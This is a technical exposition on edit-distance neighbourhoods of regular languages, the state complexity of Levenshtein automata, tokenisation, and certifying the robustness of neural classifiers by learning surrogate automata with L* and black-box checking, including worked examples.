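All these results assume the same r for every word. It may be more natural to allow more edits in longer words, since a long document is likely to have more typos than a short message. But B has one copy of A for each value of j, so it would need infinitely many copies if r had no upper limit.

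A different construction would not solve the problem, because the neighbourhood itself may not be regular. Let L = a*, the set of all words that contain only a's, and allow substitutions in up to half the letters of each word. The resulting words are those in which at most half the letters are b's. This set is the language of the counting classifier, which is not regular. Allowing insertions and deletions too, with a total budget of half the length of the original word, gives the same set.

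The counting classifier is exactly robust on a* with this budget because it labels every edited word positive. One can prove this by counting letters, but not by building a finite automaton for the neighbourhood.

The number of edits can grow with the length of the word if we limit how close together they are. Suppose that any ten consecutive letters may contain at most one substitution. An automaton can enforce this by replacing j with the number of letters since the last substitution, counted up to 9. It needs 10n states and allows up to 100 substitutions in a word of 1,000 letters. This is stricter than allowing 100 substitutions anywhere, because an attacker can't put them all in one paragraph.

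### How many words a ball contains

Over an alphabet of k letters, the Hamming ball of radius r around a word of length n contains

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)·(k − 1) + … + C(n, r)·(k − 1)^r

words, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. Each chosen position can take any of the k − 1 other letters. For n = 50, k = 2 and r = 5, the terms are 1, 50, 1,225, 19,600, 230,300 and 2,118,760, which add up to 2,369,936. The automaton B for this ball has at most 51 × 6 = 306 states. For the text of 100 lowercase letters mentioned earlier, which has about 2.5 billion variants within three substitutions, 404 states are enough.

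The size of a Levenshtein ball depends on the word as well as its length. For r = 1, the number of different words one can get by a deletion is the number of runs, where a run is a maximal block of equal letters, because deleting any letter of the same run gives the same word. With ρ runs, the ball contains

ρ + 2 + (2n + 1)·(k − 1)

words. This gives 12 for aba, which has three runs, and 10 for aaa, which has one. A word of length 50 over two letters has between 104 and 153 words in its ball, while its Hamming ball of the same radius has 51.

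The size of these balls is harder to determine for larger radii. Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, write that there are still few results on their maximum size. *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) makes a similar remark about arbitrary words and radii, though it uses "Levenshtein distance" for insertions and deletions only. A lower bound can still be found by counting insertions and substitutions separately. Inserting exactly five letters into any word of length 50 over a two-letter alphabet gives 3,847,592 different words, all of length 55. Adding the Hamming ball of radius 5, whose words all have length 50, shows that the Levenshtein ball of radius 5 contains more than 6.2 million words.

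Chauve and Zhang prove an upper bound for a smaller set, the condensed neighbourhood, which leaves out any word that begins with a shorter word of the ball. BLAST, a program that searches biological databases for similar sequences, uses such sets to find places where a match might start. For a word of length n over k letters, the condensed neighbourhood has at most (2k − 1)^r·n^r / r! words. For aba and r = 1, it contains four words, aa, ab, ba and bba, and the bound is 9. The full ball contains twelve words, so the bound does not hold for it.

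Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the size of such neighbourhoods as a reason for combining automata with random sampling.

### Levenshtein automata for a single word

A Levenshtein automaton is a finite automaton that recognises the Levenshtein ball around a given word w. B is a nondeterministic Levenshtein automaton, and determinising it with the subset construction could make it exponentially larger. This does not happen for a single word if r is fixed.

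To see why, suppose B has read m letters of the input and is in state (i, j), so that it has accounted for i letters of w. Matches and substitutions increase both i and m by 1. Only insertions and deletions change the difference between i and m, and each changes it by 1 and uses one edit. So i and m differ by at most j, which is at most r. After reading m letters, B can therefore be only at positions m − r to m + r of w, which is at most 2r + 1 positions.

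To determinise B, we only need to track m and, for each of these positions, the smallest number of edits B needs to reach it. The number of possible patterns of these edit counts depends on r but not on the length of w, so for fixed r the DFA grows only linearly with the length of w. Klaus Schulz and Stoyan Mihov used this in *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata* (2002) to construct the DFA in time linear in the length of w. However, the constant factor grows quickly with r. A rough upper bound on the number of patterns is (r + 2)^(2r+1), which is 27 for r = 1, 1,024 for r = 2 and 78,125 for r = 3, although many of these cannot occur.

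For aba and r = 1, the smallest DFA has ten states, not counting the dead state, while the NFA has eight. For the Hamming distance, a single word's automaton is already deterministic, because the next letter either matches or doesn't, and B has at most one move in each case.

The next pattern depends only on the current one and on which letters of w near position m equal the next letter read. A string of 2r + 1 bits can record these matches. The update rules therefore depend on neither w nor the alphabet, so one can compute them once for each r and use them for every word. This is the idea of a universal Levenshtein automaton, which Petar Mitankin studied in 2005. It reads a sequence of bit strings that encodes two words and accepts if the words are within distance r of each other. Spelling correctors use Levenshtein automata to find the dictionary words close to a misspelled one without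 computing the distance to each separately.

*On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighborhood* gives an algorithm, based on a variant of the Levenshtein automaton, that counts the words in a ball in time linear in the length of w. Determinism helps because each accepted word has exactly one path in a DFA, so counting paths counts words. In the NFA for aba, the same calculation would count abba twice.

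### DFA sizes for whole languages

For a regular language with more than one word, determinising B can produce many more states. Applying the subset construction directly gives up to 2^(n(r+1)) states, but many of these are unnecessary. If B can be in both (q, 2) and (q, 4), then (q, 4) is redundant, because any continuation accepted from (q, 4) is also accepted from (q, 2), with two fewer edits in total. The deterministic automaton therefore only needs to record, for each state q of A, the smallest j for which B can be in (q, j), or that q is unreachable. This gives r + 2 possibilities for each q and at most (r + 2)ⁿ − 1 combinations, excluding the one where every state is unreachable.

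Salomaa and Schofield proved this upper bound in 2007. In *State Complexity of Neighbourhoods and Approximate Pattern Matching*, Ng, Rappaport and Salomaa (2016) show that it is the best possible for additive distances in general. For every n and r, they construct an n-state NFA and an additive distance for which the smallest DFA has exactly (r + 2)ⁿ − 1 states. Each state i of the NFA has its own letter bᵢ, and repeating bᵢ raises the number of edits for that state without changing the others. An input can therefore set the n numbers independently. Any two different settings can be distinguished by choosing a state whose number is smaller in one of them and appending a suffix that requires just enough further edits that only the smaller number stays within r.

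Povarov proved a different upper bound for the Hamming distance. If A is a complete DFA (one with a transition for every state and letter), the neighbourhood has a complete DFA with at most ½·n·2^(nr) + 1 states. The table compares the bounds for an automaton with ten states.

| r | States of the NFA B | Povarov's upper bound for Hamming | General upper bound, (r + 2)ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,121 | 59,048 |
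| 2 | 30 | 5,242,881 | 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 40 | 5,368,709,121 | 9,765,624 |

Povarov's bound is smaller at r = 1 because it relies on A being deterministic. On any input, A reaches only one state without edits, so at most one state can have the number 0. For r ≥ 2, the general bound is smaller because it discards more of the redundant combinations.

Povarov also showed that the blow-up occurs at r = 1 even over a two-letter alphabet. For every n ≥ 4, some complete n-state DFA over two letters has a Hamming neighbourhood whose smallest DFA has (3/8)·n·2ⁿ − 2^(n−4) + n states. For n = 10 that is 3,786, about three quarters of the upper bound.

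There is much less evidence for larger radii. Ng and colleagues reach the general bound with examples that need 2n − 1 letters, so the alphabet grows with the automaton. Their examples also need a special distance in which some substitutions cost 1 and all other edits cost r + 1. If A has to be a DFA, their construction needs 3n − 2 letters and a quasi-distance. They leave open the exact worst case for the ordinary Levenshtein distance, where every edit costs 1. For Hamming neighbourhoods over three letters, they cite a lower bound by Shamkin of 2^(⌊n/2⌋−r), which shrinks as r grows. With n = 10 and r = 2, this lower bound is only 8 states, while the upper bound is over a million.

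The languages people want to check can also need far fewer states than the worst case. The smallest DFA for {aⁿ : n ≥ 3} has four states, so the general bound for its 1-neighbourhood is 80. This neighbourhood consists of the words with at most one b and at least two a's. A DFA for it only has to count a's up to two and b's up to one, which takes six states.

The number of states also depends on the type of distance. Under the prefix distance, Ng and colleagues give an upper bound of n·(r + 1) − r(r + 1)/2 states when A is a DFA with n states and n is greater than r. With n = 10 and r = 3, this bound is 34, compared with the general bound of 9,765,624 for additive distances. Once two words differ under the prefix distance, every later letter counts towards the distance, so the automaton does not have to track many possible alignments at once.

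These DFA sizes matter for robustness because building the specification Σ* \ N_r(L) requires determinising B. A robustness check can avoid that step by keeping N_r(L) as an NFA and complementing the learned surrogate, which is already deterministic.

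## When an edit should leave the label unchanged

We can construct N_r(L) for every regular L and every r, including choices for which a classifier should not be robust. If an edit removes "not" from "not good", a film-review classifier should change its label. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers to withstand edits, and accuracy fell more on film reviews than on the other four datasets. They suggest that a review's label may depend more often on single words such as "not".

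Let T be the true class, the set of words that should be labelled positive. The edits preserve the true label on L if N_r(L) ⊆ T. Otherwise, some word v in N_r(L) lies outside T, and any classifier that is robust on L wrongly labels v positive. In that case, a robustness certificate for L and r proves that the classifier makes a mistake.

### Classes that are closed under edits

The whole positive class, L = L(R), is robust at r = 1 only if it is empty or Σ*. These are the only languages closed under single Levenshtein edits, meaning that any insertion, deletion or substitution in a word of the language gives another word of the language. For any other classifier, this rules out the most convenient choice of L, in which one certificate would cover every positive input.

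To prove this, suppose that K is closed under single edits and contains a word u, and let v be any word. We can turn u into v by deleting all the letters of u one at a time, then inserting the letters of v one at a time. Each step is a single edit, so every intermediate word is in K, and so is v. Hence K = Σ*.

On any path of single edits from a positive word to a negative one, the label has to change at some step. A classifier that gives both answers is therefore never robust at r = 1 on its whole positive class or on its whole negative class. With the counting classifier, deleting the letter from the word a gives the empty word, which is positive because it is a tie, and inserting b then changes the label. Better training can't remove such pairs of neighbouring words with different labels, since a perfect classifier has them too.

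Closure under substitutions alone is slightly less restrictive. If K is closed under single substitutions and contains a word u, then it contains every word of the same length, because substitutions can turn u into any of them one letter at a time. Membership in K therefore depends only on length.

Many languages are closed under insertions alone, such as the words with at least three a's. But the two classes of a non-constant classifier can't both be closed under insertions. If u is positive and v is negative, we can get uv by inserting the letters of v after u or the letters of u before v, so uv would have to be both positive and negative. Similarly, adding bytes that never run to a harmful program leaves it harmful, but adding arbitrary code to a harmless program can make it harmful.

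| Allowed edits | Languages closed under them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| insertions and deletions, with or without substitutions | only the empty language and Σ* | none other |
| substitutions | those where only the length matters | words of even length |
| insertions | those that keep a word when it gains letters | at least three a's |
| deletions | those that keep a word when it loses letters | at most two b's |
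| swaps of neighbouring letters | those where only the number of each letter matters | the counting classifier |
| insertions and deletions of the letter a | those where the a's do not matter | an even number of b's |

One remedy is to choose L inside the robust core of T, away from the class boundary. This fails if the core is empty, as it is at r = 1 when T is the set of words with an even number of b's. In that case, one has to restrict the edits instead.

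If T is regular, its smallest DFA determines which edits are safe, meaning that they never change the true label of any word. Inserting or deleting a letter x is safe exactly when x loops on every state. If x instead leads from a state q to a different state p, then some suffix is accepted from only one of them, because the DFA is the smallest. Inserting x between a word that reaches q and this suffix therefore changes the label. By the same reasoning, replacing x by y is safe exactly when x and y lead to the same state from every state. For example, in the two-state DFA for words with an even number of b's, the letter a loops on both states, so inserting or deleting any number of a's leaves the label unchanged.

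### The distances in the 2021 experiments

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested robustness on four languages and chose a distance to suit each. The first language is the set of even-length words over a and b, paired with the Hamming distance. This distance allows only substitutions, which preserve a word's length and therefore its true label. The Levenshtein distance also allows insertions, and a single insertion would change the true label of any word.

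The second language, c(a+b)*c, consists of the words that begin and end with c and have only a's and b's in between. The plain Hamming distance would be unsuitable because replacing the first c always gives a negative word. The paper therefore uses the Hamming distance when both words belong to the language and have the same length, and infinity otherwise. Edits can then only change a's to b's or b's to a's. The ball of radius r = 5 around a word of length 50 still contains 1,925,357 words, all truly positive.

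Taken literally, this definition puts a word outside the language at infinite distance even from itself, which violates the paper's first axiom. The ball around such a negative word is then empty, so the network counts as robust there whatever it outputs. Half of the 200 words sampled for each certification experiment were negative, so if the code followed the definition, the checks on those words could not fail for this language.

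The definition also uses the true class. One could do the same for any T by setting the distance between words with different true labels to infinity. Every class would then be closed under the remaining edits, but this requires knowing the correct label of every word, as with the oracle in the 2018 rule-extraction paper. A better rule for this language counts only substitutions between a and b, at any position. It gives the same balls around positive words and sensible balls around negative words, because a and b lead to the same state from every state of the minimal DFA.

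The other two languages come from a communication protocol and a shopping site. In the alternating-bit protocol, a sender marks its messages 0 and 1 in turn and waits for an acknowledgement with the same bit before sending the next message. Many ordinary edits would break the protocol. For example, deleting ack0 from msg0, ack0, msg1 leaves msg1 sent before msg0 was acknowledged. Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead allow only insertions of the letter dummy, which loops on every state of the automaton and so can't change the true label. They do the same for the shopping site, whose automaton has seven other letters.

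This distance counts only insertions, so it isn't symmetric, but the neighbourhood is still regular. If the distance also counted deletions of dummies, the ball would be larger around any test word that already contains some. Test words may well contain dummies, since the automata used to sample them have the dummy loops. Both versions preserve the true label, because neither inserting nor removing a dummy changes the state. The balls are large even though the dummy is the only letter that can be inserted. For a word of 50 letters without dummies and r = 5, the ball contains C(56, 5) = 3,819,816 words.

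With these distances (and the correction for negative words), a network that has learned its language perfectly passes at every radius, and any adversarial example is also a classification error. The tests avoid the conflict between robustness and correctness, but only because their designers knew the languages exactly.

### Characters and tokens

For text, we must also choose the alphabet that the edits apply to. A typist changes characters, but a language model takes tokens as input, each standing for a string of one or more characters. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. One common method, MaxMatch, works from left to right, always taking the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text.

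A single character edit can change every token. Suppose that the tokens are a, b, ab and ba, and the text is ab repeated fifty times. MaxMatch splits it into fifty copies of the token ab. If we delete the first a, MaxMatch splits the remaining text into 49 copies of ba and a final b. The two sequences have no token in common, so their Levenshtein distance over tokens is 50, and a guarantee against 49 token edits would not cover this one deletion. Conversely, one token edit can equal many character edits, because deleting a long token can remove a whole English word. Huang and colleagues use a third alphabet, the chunks of text between spaces, and count edits to those chunks whatever tokeniser the model has.

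If a method uses only the classifier's outputs, it can treat the tokeniser and the network as a single classifier of character strings, and the definition of robustness applies unchanged. But a method that tracks the network's internal values must convert the character-level neighbourhood into the set of token sequences the network could receive.

Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, use a transducer that reads characters and writes a token whenever it has read all of that token's characters. Running it alongside the automaton for N_r(L) and keeping only what it writes gives an automaton for the token sequences that spell a word of N_r(L). Another way to build this automaton is to follow each token's characters from every state and, if the path exists, add a direct transition labelled with the token, as Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022) do for the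 language model GPT-2 in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*. This needs no new states, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each state may have a great many transitions. Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the conversion takes polynomial time and keeps a deterministic automaton deterministic, but their proof starts from a DFA, and the DFA for N_r(L) can be exponentially larger than the NFA.

A text usually has several tokenisations. The word "The" has four in GPT-2: The, T-he, Th-e and T-h-e. A string of n characters can have up to 2^(n−1), one for each way of cutting it into pieces. With the tokens a, b and ab, the twelve words within one edit of aba have 22 tokenisations in total, because each occurrence of ab can be one token or two.

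The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the tokeniser picks one, called the canonical tokenisation. Cognetta and Okazaki give the example of "racecar", which a model might generate as r, a, ce, car although its tokeniser would produce race, car. Because the network's input is the token sequence, the model can behave quite differently after the two versions. A classifier may therefore be robust on all the canonical sequences and fail on another tokenisation of the same text. If users can only submit text, the classifier never receives non-canonical sequences, and a check over all tokenisations would be needlessly strict. Non-canonical sequences do occur in a model's own output. Kuchnik and colleagues found them in about 3% of unprompted samples from GPT-2 and 2% from the larger GPT-2 XL.

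The canonical tokenisations of a regular language are themselves a regular language under byte-pair encoding (BPE), the tokenisation method of GPT-2, as well as under MaxMatch. BPE starts with single characters and merges neighbouring tokens according to a ranked list of pairs. The merges need not proceed from left to right, but one can apply the list in order, making each merge wherever possible before moving on to the next. Cognetta and Okazaki represent each merge by a transducer with three states and apply these transducers one after another. They prove that the size of the resulting automaton is polynomial in the size of the pattern, the number of merges and the size of the vocabulary. A simple estimate would instead triple with every merge, making the automaton impractically large after only 30 merges, and real tokenisers can have tens of thousands.

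*Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (2024) gives another way to keep only the canonical tokenisations. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the correct BPE tokenisations, which can then be intersected with the automaton for all tokenisations of N_r(L). The number of states is modest, but each state may have very many transitions.

### Querying language models with edited patterns

ReLM, built by Kuchnik and colleagues, was an early use of edit neighbourhoods on language models. The user writes a regular expression, and ReLM returns matching strings that the model can generate, either listed from most to least probable or sampled at random. Users can also declare changes that should not affect the meaning of the query, such as minor misspellings. An edit option replaces the pattern's language L with N_1(L), and users can apply it repeatedly to allow more edits.

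Kuchnik and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL for gender bias by sampling 5,000 sentences for each gender in which a man or a woman "was trained in" one of ten subjects. With canonical tokenisations and no edits, a chi-squared test for a link between gender and subject gave a p-value of about 10⁻²²⁹. They then allowed one character edit, which a reader might dismiss as a typo. The link remained highly significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴, but the direction of the bias reversed for art and business.

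Another experiment searched for insults that the model would produce given the preceding text. Allowing one edit and all tokenisations yielded 2.5 times as many successes as the standard search. Some were false positives because an edit that the user had declared harmless had changed the insult itself.

ReLM tests a model but does not certify it. Its random samples give only estimates, and its ordered search normally stops long before it has covered every string that matches the pattern. If the pattern matches finitely many strings and the search runs to the end, it shows which of them the model can generate under the chosen decoding rule. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated several of the experiments with smaller samples. They found that ReLM extracted memorised web addresses about 10 times as fast as ordinary sampling, compared with 15 times in the original.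 They mention Levenshtein automata as a way to handle misspellings but report no experiment with edits.

*BEAVER* (2025) replaces such estimates with guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a constraint. It keeps a tree of partial responses and at each step extends one unfinished response by every possible token, which can only narrow the gap between the bounds. The constraint must be decidable for complete responses, so membership in N_r(L) would qualify. But the bounds apply to a single prompt, and robustness to edits in that prompt would require a bound that holds for all its edited versions.

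*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland et al., 2026) gives a method for computing the probability that a model generates a given text. This probability is the sum over all the text's tokenisations, whose number grows exponentially with length. The method groups token sequences by shared beginnings, so that one prefix probability covers all continuations. It works for transducers that turn each string into exactly one output, such as those that convert tokens to bytes. A transducer for Levenshtein edits maps a word to every word in its edit-distance ball, so it does not fit this framework directly.

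*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sums probabilities over an edit ball to measure how readily a model reproduces a passage from its training data. In one example, the model generates the exact passage with probability 0.1431. Adding the probabilities of two slightly altered versions raises the total to 0.3579, which is a lower bound for the whole ball.

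## Checking robustness by learning a surrogate automaton

If a classifier is a DFA, we can decide robustness exactly by searching for a word that lies in N_r(L) and gets the wrong label. We cannot search a neural network this way, but we can run it on any word and look at the label. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use these labels to learn a surrogate automaton, a DFA that approximates the network, and then search the surrogate. They call the procedure property-directed verification (PDV) because it checks every version of the surrogate against the property during learning.

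### Learning an automaton from queries

PDV builds on L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. L* learns an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a DFA, called the hypothesis, is correct, and returns a word on which it is wrong if it isn't. For a network, a membership query takes a single run. Equivalence queries are harder because no algorithm can decide for every RNN whether it agrees with a given DFA on all words, so PDV needs a substitute for them.

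L* forms the states of its hypothesis by grouping prefixes. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for every word w, uw is in the language exactly when vw is. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, on which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) bases its account of L*, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and these classes are the states of its smallest DFA. L* cannot try every continuation w, so it compares prefixes using a finite list of suffixes and extends the list when necessary.

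L* keeps its results in an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. A cell contains 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that represent states. The lower part holds their extensions by one letter, which determine the transitions. Before L* can build a DFA, the table must have two properties:

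- **Closed.** Every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one does not, some transition leads to a state that is missing, so L* moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
- **Consistent.** If two upper prefixes have equal rows, their rows are still equal after adding the same letter to both. If they are not, one state would need two different transitions for that letter. L* then adds a new suffix, made of the letter followed by the suffix on which the longer prefixes differ.

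Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state of the hypothesis. The row of the empty word is the start state, a state is final if its row has a 1 under the empty suffix, and the letter x leads from the row of u to the row of ux. If the hypothesis is wrong on some word, L* adds that word and all its prefixes to the upper part and repairs the table. Each counterexample adds at least one state, and no hypothesis has more states than the smallest DFA for the language. If that DFA has n states, L* therefore finds it after at most n − 1 counterexamples.

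### The steps of PDV

Suppose that R labels every word of L positive. PDV learns the language of the inverted classifier R̄, and an adversarial example is then a word in N_r(L) that R̄ labels positive. PDV repeats four steps:

1. **Learn.** L* queries R̄ until the table is closed and consistent, and builds a hypothesis H.
2. **Search.** PDV looks for a word that both H and the automaton for N_r(L) accept.
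3. **Confirm or refute.** If the search finds such a word w, PDV runs the network on it. If R labels w negative, w is an adversarial example, and PDV reports it and stops. If not, H is wrong on w, so PDV passes w to L* as a counterexample and goes back to step 1.
4. **Sample.** If the search finds nothing, PDV draws random words and looks for one that R̄ labels positive and H rejects. If it finds one, the word goes to L* as a counterexample. If the whole sample contains none, PDV reports that R is robust and stops.

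An adversarial example from step 3 is certain because the network itself has labelled it, but the robustness reported in step 4 has only a statistical guarantee. Searching H doesn't require running the network, while sampling may take thousands of runs, so PDV saves work by sampling only when the search finds nothing. If R labels L negative, PDV learns L(R) itself and the steps are otherwise the same.

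Step 4 checks only for words that R̄ accepts and H rejects, whereas an equivalence query would also check for words that H accepts and R̄ rejects. The one-sided check is enough, because if L(R̄) ⊆ L(H) and H accepts no word of N_r(L), then R̄ accepts no word of N_r(L) either. H may accept any number of words that R̄ rejects, as long as they lie outside the neighbourhood.

A word found in step 4 may also lie in N_r(L), in which case it is already an adversarial example. The published algorithm still passes it to L*. The next hypothesis must agree with the table, so it accepts the word, and the next search will therefore find at least one word. Checking immediately whether the word is in N_r(L) would save that round.

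### Searching the product

Khmelnitsky and colleagues state their robustness result with a DFA for Σ* \ N_r(L) as the specification. PDV does not have to build this DFA, because it uses the specification only in step 2, to look for a word that H accepts and the specification rejects. Such a word is a member of L(H) ∩ N_r(L), so we can run H alongside the neighbourhood automaton B and leave B nondeterministic.

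The states of this product are triples (h, q, j), where h is a state of H, q is a state of the automaton A for L, and j is the number of edits made so far. When B makes a silent move for a deleted letter, h does not change. If H has k states and A has n, the product has at most k·n·(r + 1) states. For the web shop's log format with r = 2, a surrogate with 20 states gives a product with at most 240 states. After we remove the silent moves, a breadth-first search either finds a shortest word that both automata accept or shows that there is none.

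Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, had already combined learning and checking in this way. They considered systems such as telephone switches, which a customer may want to test without access to the design. Their specification is a possibly nondeterministic automaton that accepts the forbidden behaviours. They intersect it with the current hypothesis, try any word that both accept on the real system, and give the word to Angluin's algorithm if the system and the hypothesis behave differently. In a robustness check, N_r(L) is the set of forbidden behaviours.

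The two procedures differ when the intersection is empty. Peled and colleagues assume a known upper bound on the number of states of the system and run a systematic test that finds any difference between the hypothesis and a system within that bound. The time this test takes grows exponentially with the number of states that the hypothesis might be missing. They prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable, using "combination lock" automata, which advance only on the next letter of one particular sequence and return to the start on any other letter. A malware detector that fails only on files containing one particular string of five bytes has the same structure, with about 1.1 trillion possible strings.

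Even when the number of states of an RNN can be bounded, the bound is too large to be useful. For example, a hidden vector of 100 numbers with 32 bits each can take 2^3200 values. PDV therefore replaces the systematic test with random sampling.

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) points out that most later users of automata learning checked only the last hypothesis instead of every one. The paper compares the two policies on 77 models of protocol implementations and controllers. Where the full model was learnable, checking every hypothesis found the violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the last.

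### A worked run on the counting classifier

Take the counting classifier again, with L = {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}, the Levenshtein distance and r = 2. The inverted classifier labels a word positive if it has more b's than a's, and N_2(L) contains the words with at most two b's and at least one a.

L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The extension b has the row 1, which does not yet occur in the upper part, so L* moves b up and adds ba and bb below. The table is then closed and consistent:

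| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty |
|---|---|---|
| upper | empty | 0 |
| upper | b | 1 |
| lower | a | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 |
| lower | bb | 1 |

The hypothesis has two states. From either state, a leads to the state with row 0 and b leads to the state with row 1, which is final, so the hypothesis accepts exactly the words that end in b. The shortest such word in N_2(L) is ab. The network labels ab positive because it is a tie, so ab is not an adversarial example and the hypothesis is wrong.

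L* adds a and ab to the upper part. The empty prefix and a now both have the row 0, but adding b to each gives b, with row 1, and ab, with row 0. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding the suffix b:

| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty | Suffix: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | empty | 0 | 1 |
| upper | a | 0 | 0 |
| upper | b | 1 | 1 |
| upper | ab | 0 | 1 |
| lower | aa | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 1 |
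| lower | bb | 1 | 1 |
| lower | aba | 0 | 0 |
| lower | abb | 1 | 1 |

The upper part has three distinct rows, so the new hypothesis has three states. They track the surplus of b's over a's read so far, kept between −1 and +1 at each step. The row 0 1 stands for a surplus of 0, the row 0 0 for −1 and the row 1 1 for +1. The automaton starts at 0, goes up on b and down on a, and stays where it is if it would leave the range. The only final state is +1.

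The shortest words that this hypothesis and the neighbourhood automaton both accept are abb and bab. If the search tries letters in alphabetical order, it finds abb. The network labels abb negative, so PDV reports it as an adversarial example.

The surrogate still approximates the network poorly. It rejects bba, the remaining adversarial example at this radius, because the cap makes it count only one of the two initial b's. It accepts aabb, which is a tie, because it counts only one of the two a's. If the search had returned aabb, running the network on it would have exposed the error, and learning would have continued.

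The whole run needs the network's labels for only 14 words, including abb. L* queried abb as an extension of ab before it built the three-state hypothesis. Pellen and colleagues extend black-box checking with a monitor that compares every query made during learning with the specification. With such a monitor, PDV would have reported abb as soon as the network labelled it.

### When the classifier is robust

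At r = 1, the counting classifier is robust on the same L. The neighbourhood now contains the words with at most one b and at least two a's. The hypothesis "ends in b" yields the word aab, which the network classifies differently. L* then adds the suffixes b and bb and builds a four-state automaton that tracks the surplus of b's from −2 to +1. No word in the neighbourhood takes this automaton to +1, so the search finds no counterexample and PDV turns to sampling.

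A random sample soon contains a word such as bba, which has more b's than a's, but which the surrogate rejects. L* then raises the upper cap to 2, and the word bbbaa refutes the new hypothesis. Every hypothesis L* builds for this language is a counter with caps, and for any upper cap K, the word with K + 1 b's followed by K a's is a counterexample. No DFA can match the network, because the network's language is not regular.

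PDV would never stop on this example if the test in step 4 were exact. It does stop with random sampling, because a word can refute the surrogate only if its surplus of b's exceeds K at some point, and such words become rarer as K grows. If random words have nine letters on average and both letters are equally likely, the probability of drawing such a word is multiplied by about 0.63 each time K rises by 1. Eventually a whole sample contains no such word, and PDV correctly reports that the classifier is robust, although the surrogate is still wrong on infinitely many words.

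The lower cap matters less. With a cap of −2, the surrogate accepts aaabbb, which is a tie. This word has three b's, so it lies outside N_1(L), and no step of PDV checks for errors of this kind.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that PDV may run indefinitely on other networks. If the network's language is regular, L* produces only finitely many hypotheses, but there may be far too many to be practical. In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine guaranteed termination by limiting the number of states and the length of the words in membership queries, but their procedure may return a poor approximation.

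How quickly step 4 finds differences depends on the words it draws. The journal version of PDV compares three ways of drawing them. The first picks letters at random and stops after each letter with a fixed probability. The second draws both from words that the current surrogate accepts and from words it rejects. The third searches the tree of all words and prioritises those whose network score is close to the threshold, where a small change is most likely to flip the label.

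### From one counterexample to a family

The surrogate can also show how an error might generalise, because its loops indicate which parts of a word may be repeatable. If a counterexample w splits into w₁w₂, and w₁ leads to a state with a loop labelled ℓ in the product of H and the specification, then every word w₁ℓⁿw₂ ends in the same state as w. All these words may be counterexamples too if the surrogate resembles the network closely enough.

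Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a family a "faulty flow". For each prefix of a counterexample and each loop at the state it reaches, they run the network on w₁ℓⁿw₂ for n from 1 to 100. They declare a faulty flow if more than 20 of these words are counterexamples. In one of their tests with an ordinary specification, PDV found the counterexample abcee, and the surrogate had a loop labelled abce. Every word made of 1 to 100 copies of abce followed by e was a counterexample.

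Running the network on the family is essential, as the counting classifier shows. After reading the first letter of abb, both the three-state surrogate and the smallest DFA for N_2(L) are in a state that loops on a. The loop suggests the family abb, aabb, aaabb and so on. But aabb has as many a's as b's, and the longer words have more a's than b's, so the network labels every word in the family positive except abb.

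In a robustness check, the repeated part has to come from L. The edit count j in the neighbourhood automaton never goes down, so a path that returns to the same pair (q, j) cannot contain an edit. If L is a single word, the automaton has no loops, so there are no infinite families to find. The web shop's log format has loops, since a visit may contain any number of "view" events. Suppose a network labels every log with two "pay" events as suspicious. PDV might find the short log "log in", "pay", "pay", "log out", which is one insertion away from a normal visit. The loop on "view" then extends this log to a family with every possible number of page views.

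### Random testing with and without an automaton

The simplest alternative to PDV is statistical model checking (SMC), which draws random words and tests whether each one violates the specification, without learning an automaton. If the words come from all of Σ*, few are useful for checking robustness. Only about one in 475 million words of length 50 over two letters lies in a given Hamming ball of radius 5.

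In their robustness experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore edit the input word at random within the allowed distance. Every word drawn is then relevant, but some may be more likely than others. For example, there are eight ways to insert an a or a b into aba. The words aaba, abba and abaa each arise in two ways, but baba and abab each arise in only one.

A variant called NAG-SMC (for "neighbourhood-automata generation") removes this bias. It builds the automaton for the neighbourhood and then draws uniformly from the words of a given length that the automaton accepts. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* describes the usual method. It first counts the words of length m that lead from s to a final state, for every state s and every length m. It then builds a word letter by letter, choosing each move with a probability proportional to the number of ways to complete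 the word afterwards.

Of the five words of length 4 within one edit of aba, four begin with a and one begins with b, so the sampler picks a as the first letter with probability 4/5. Of the four words that begin with a, three continue with b, so it then picks b with probability 3/4. Overall, it generates each of the five words with probability 1/5.

Because the method counts paths, it needs a DFA to give every word the same chance of being chosen. For long words, the counts have hundreds of digits, which makes the arithmetic slow. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a 2012 algorithm by Olivier Bernardi and Omer Giménez, whose average number of bit operations grows linearly with the length of the word.

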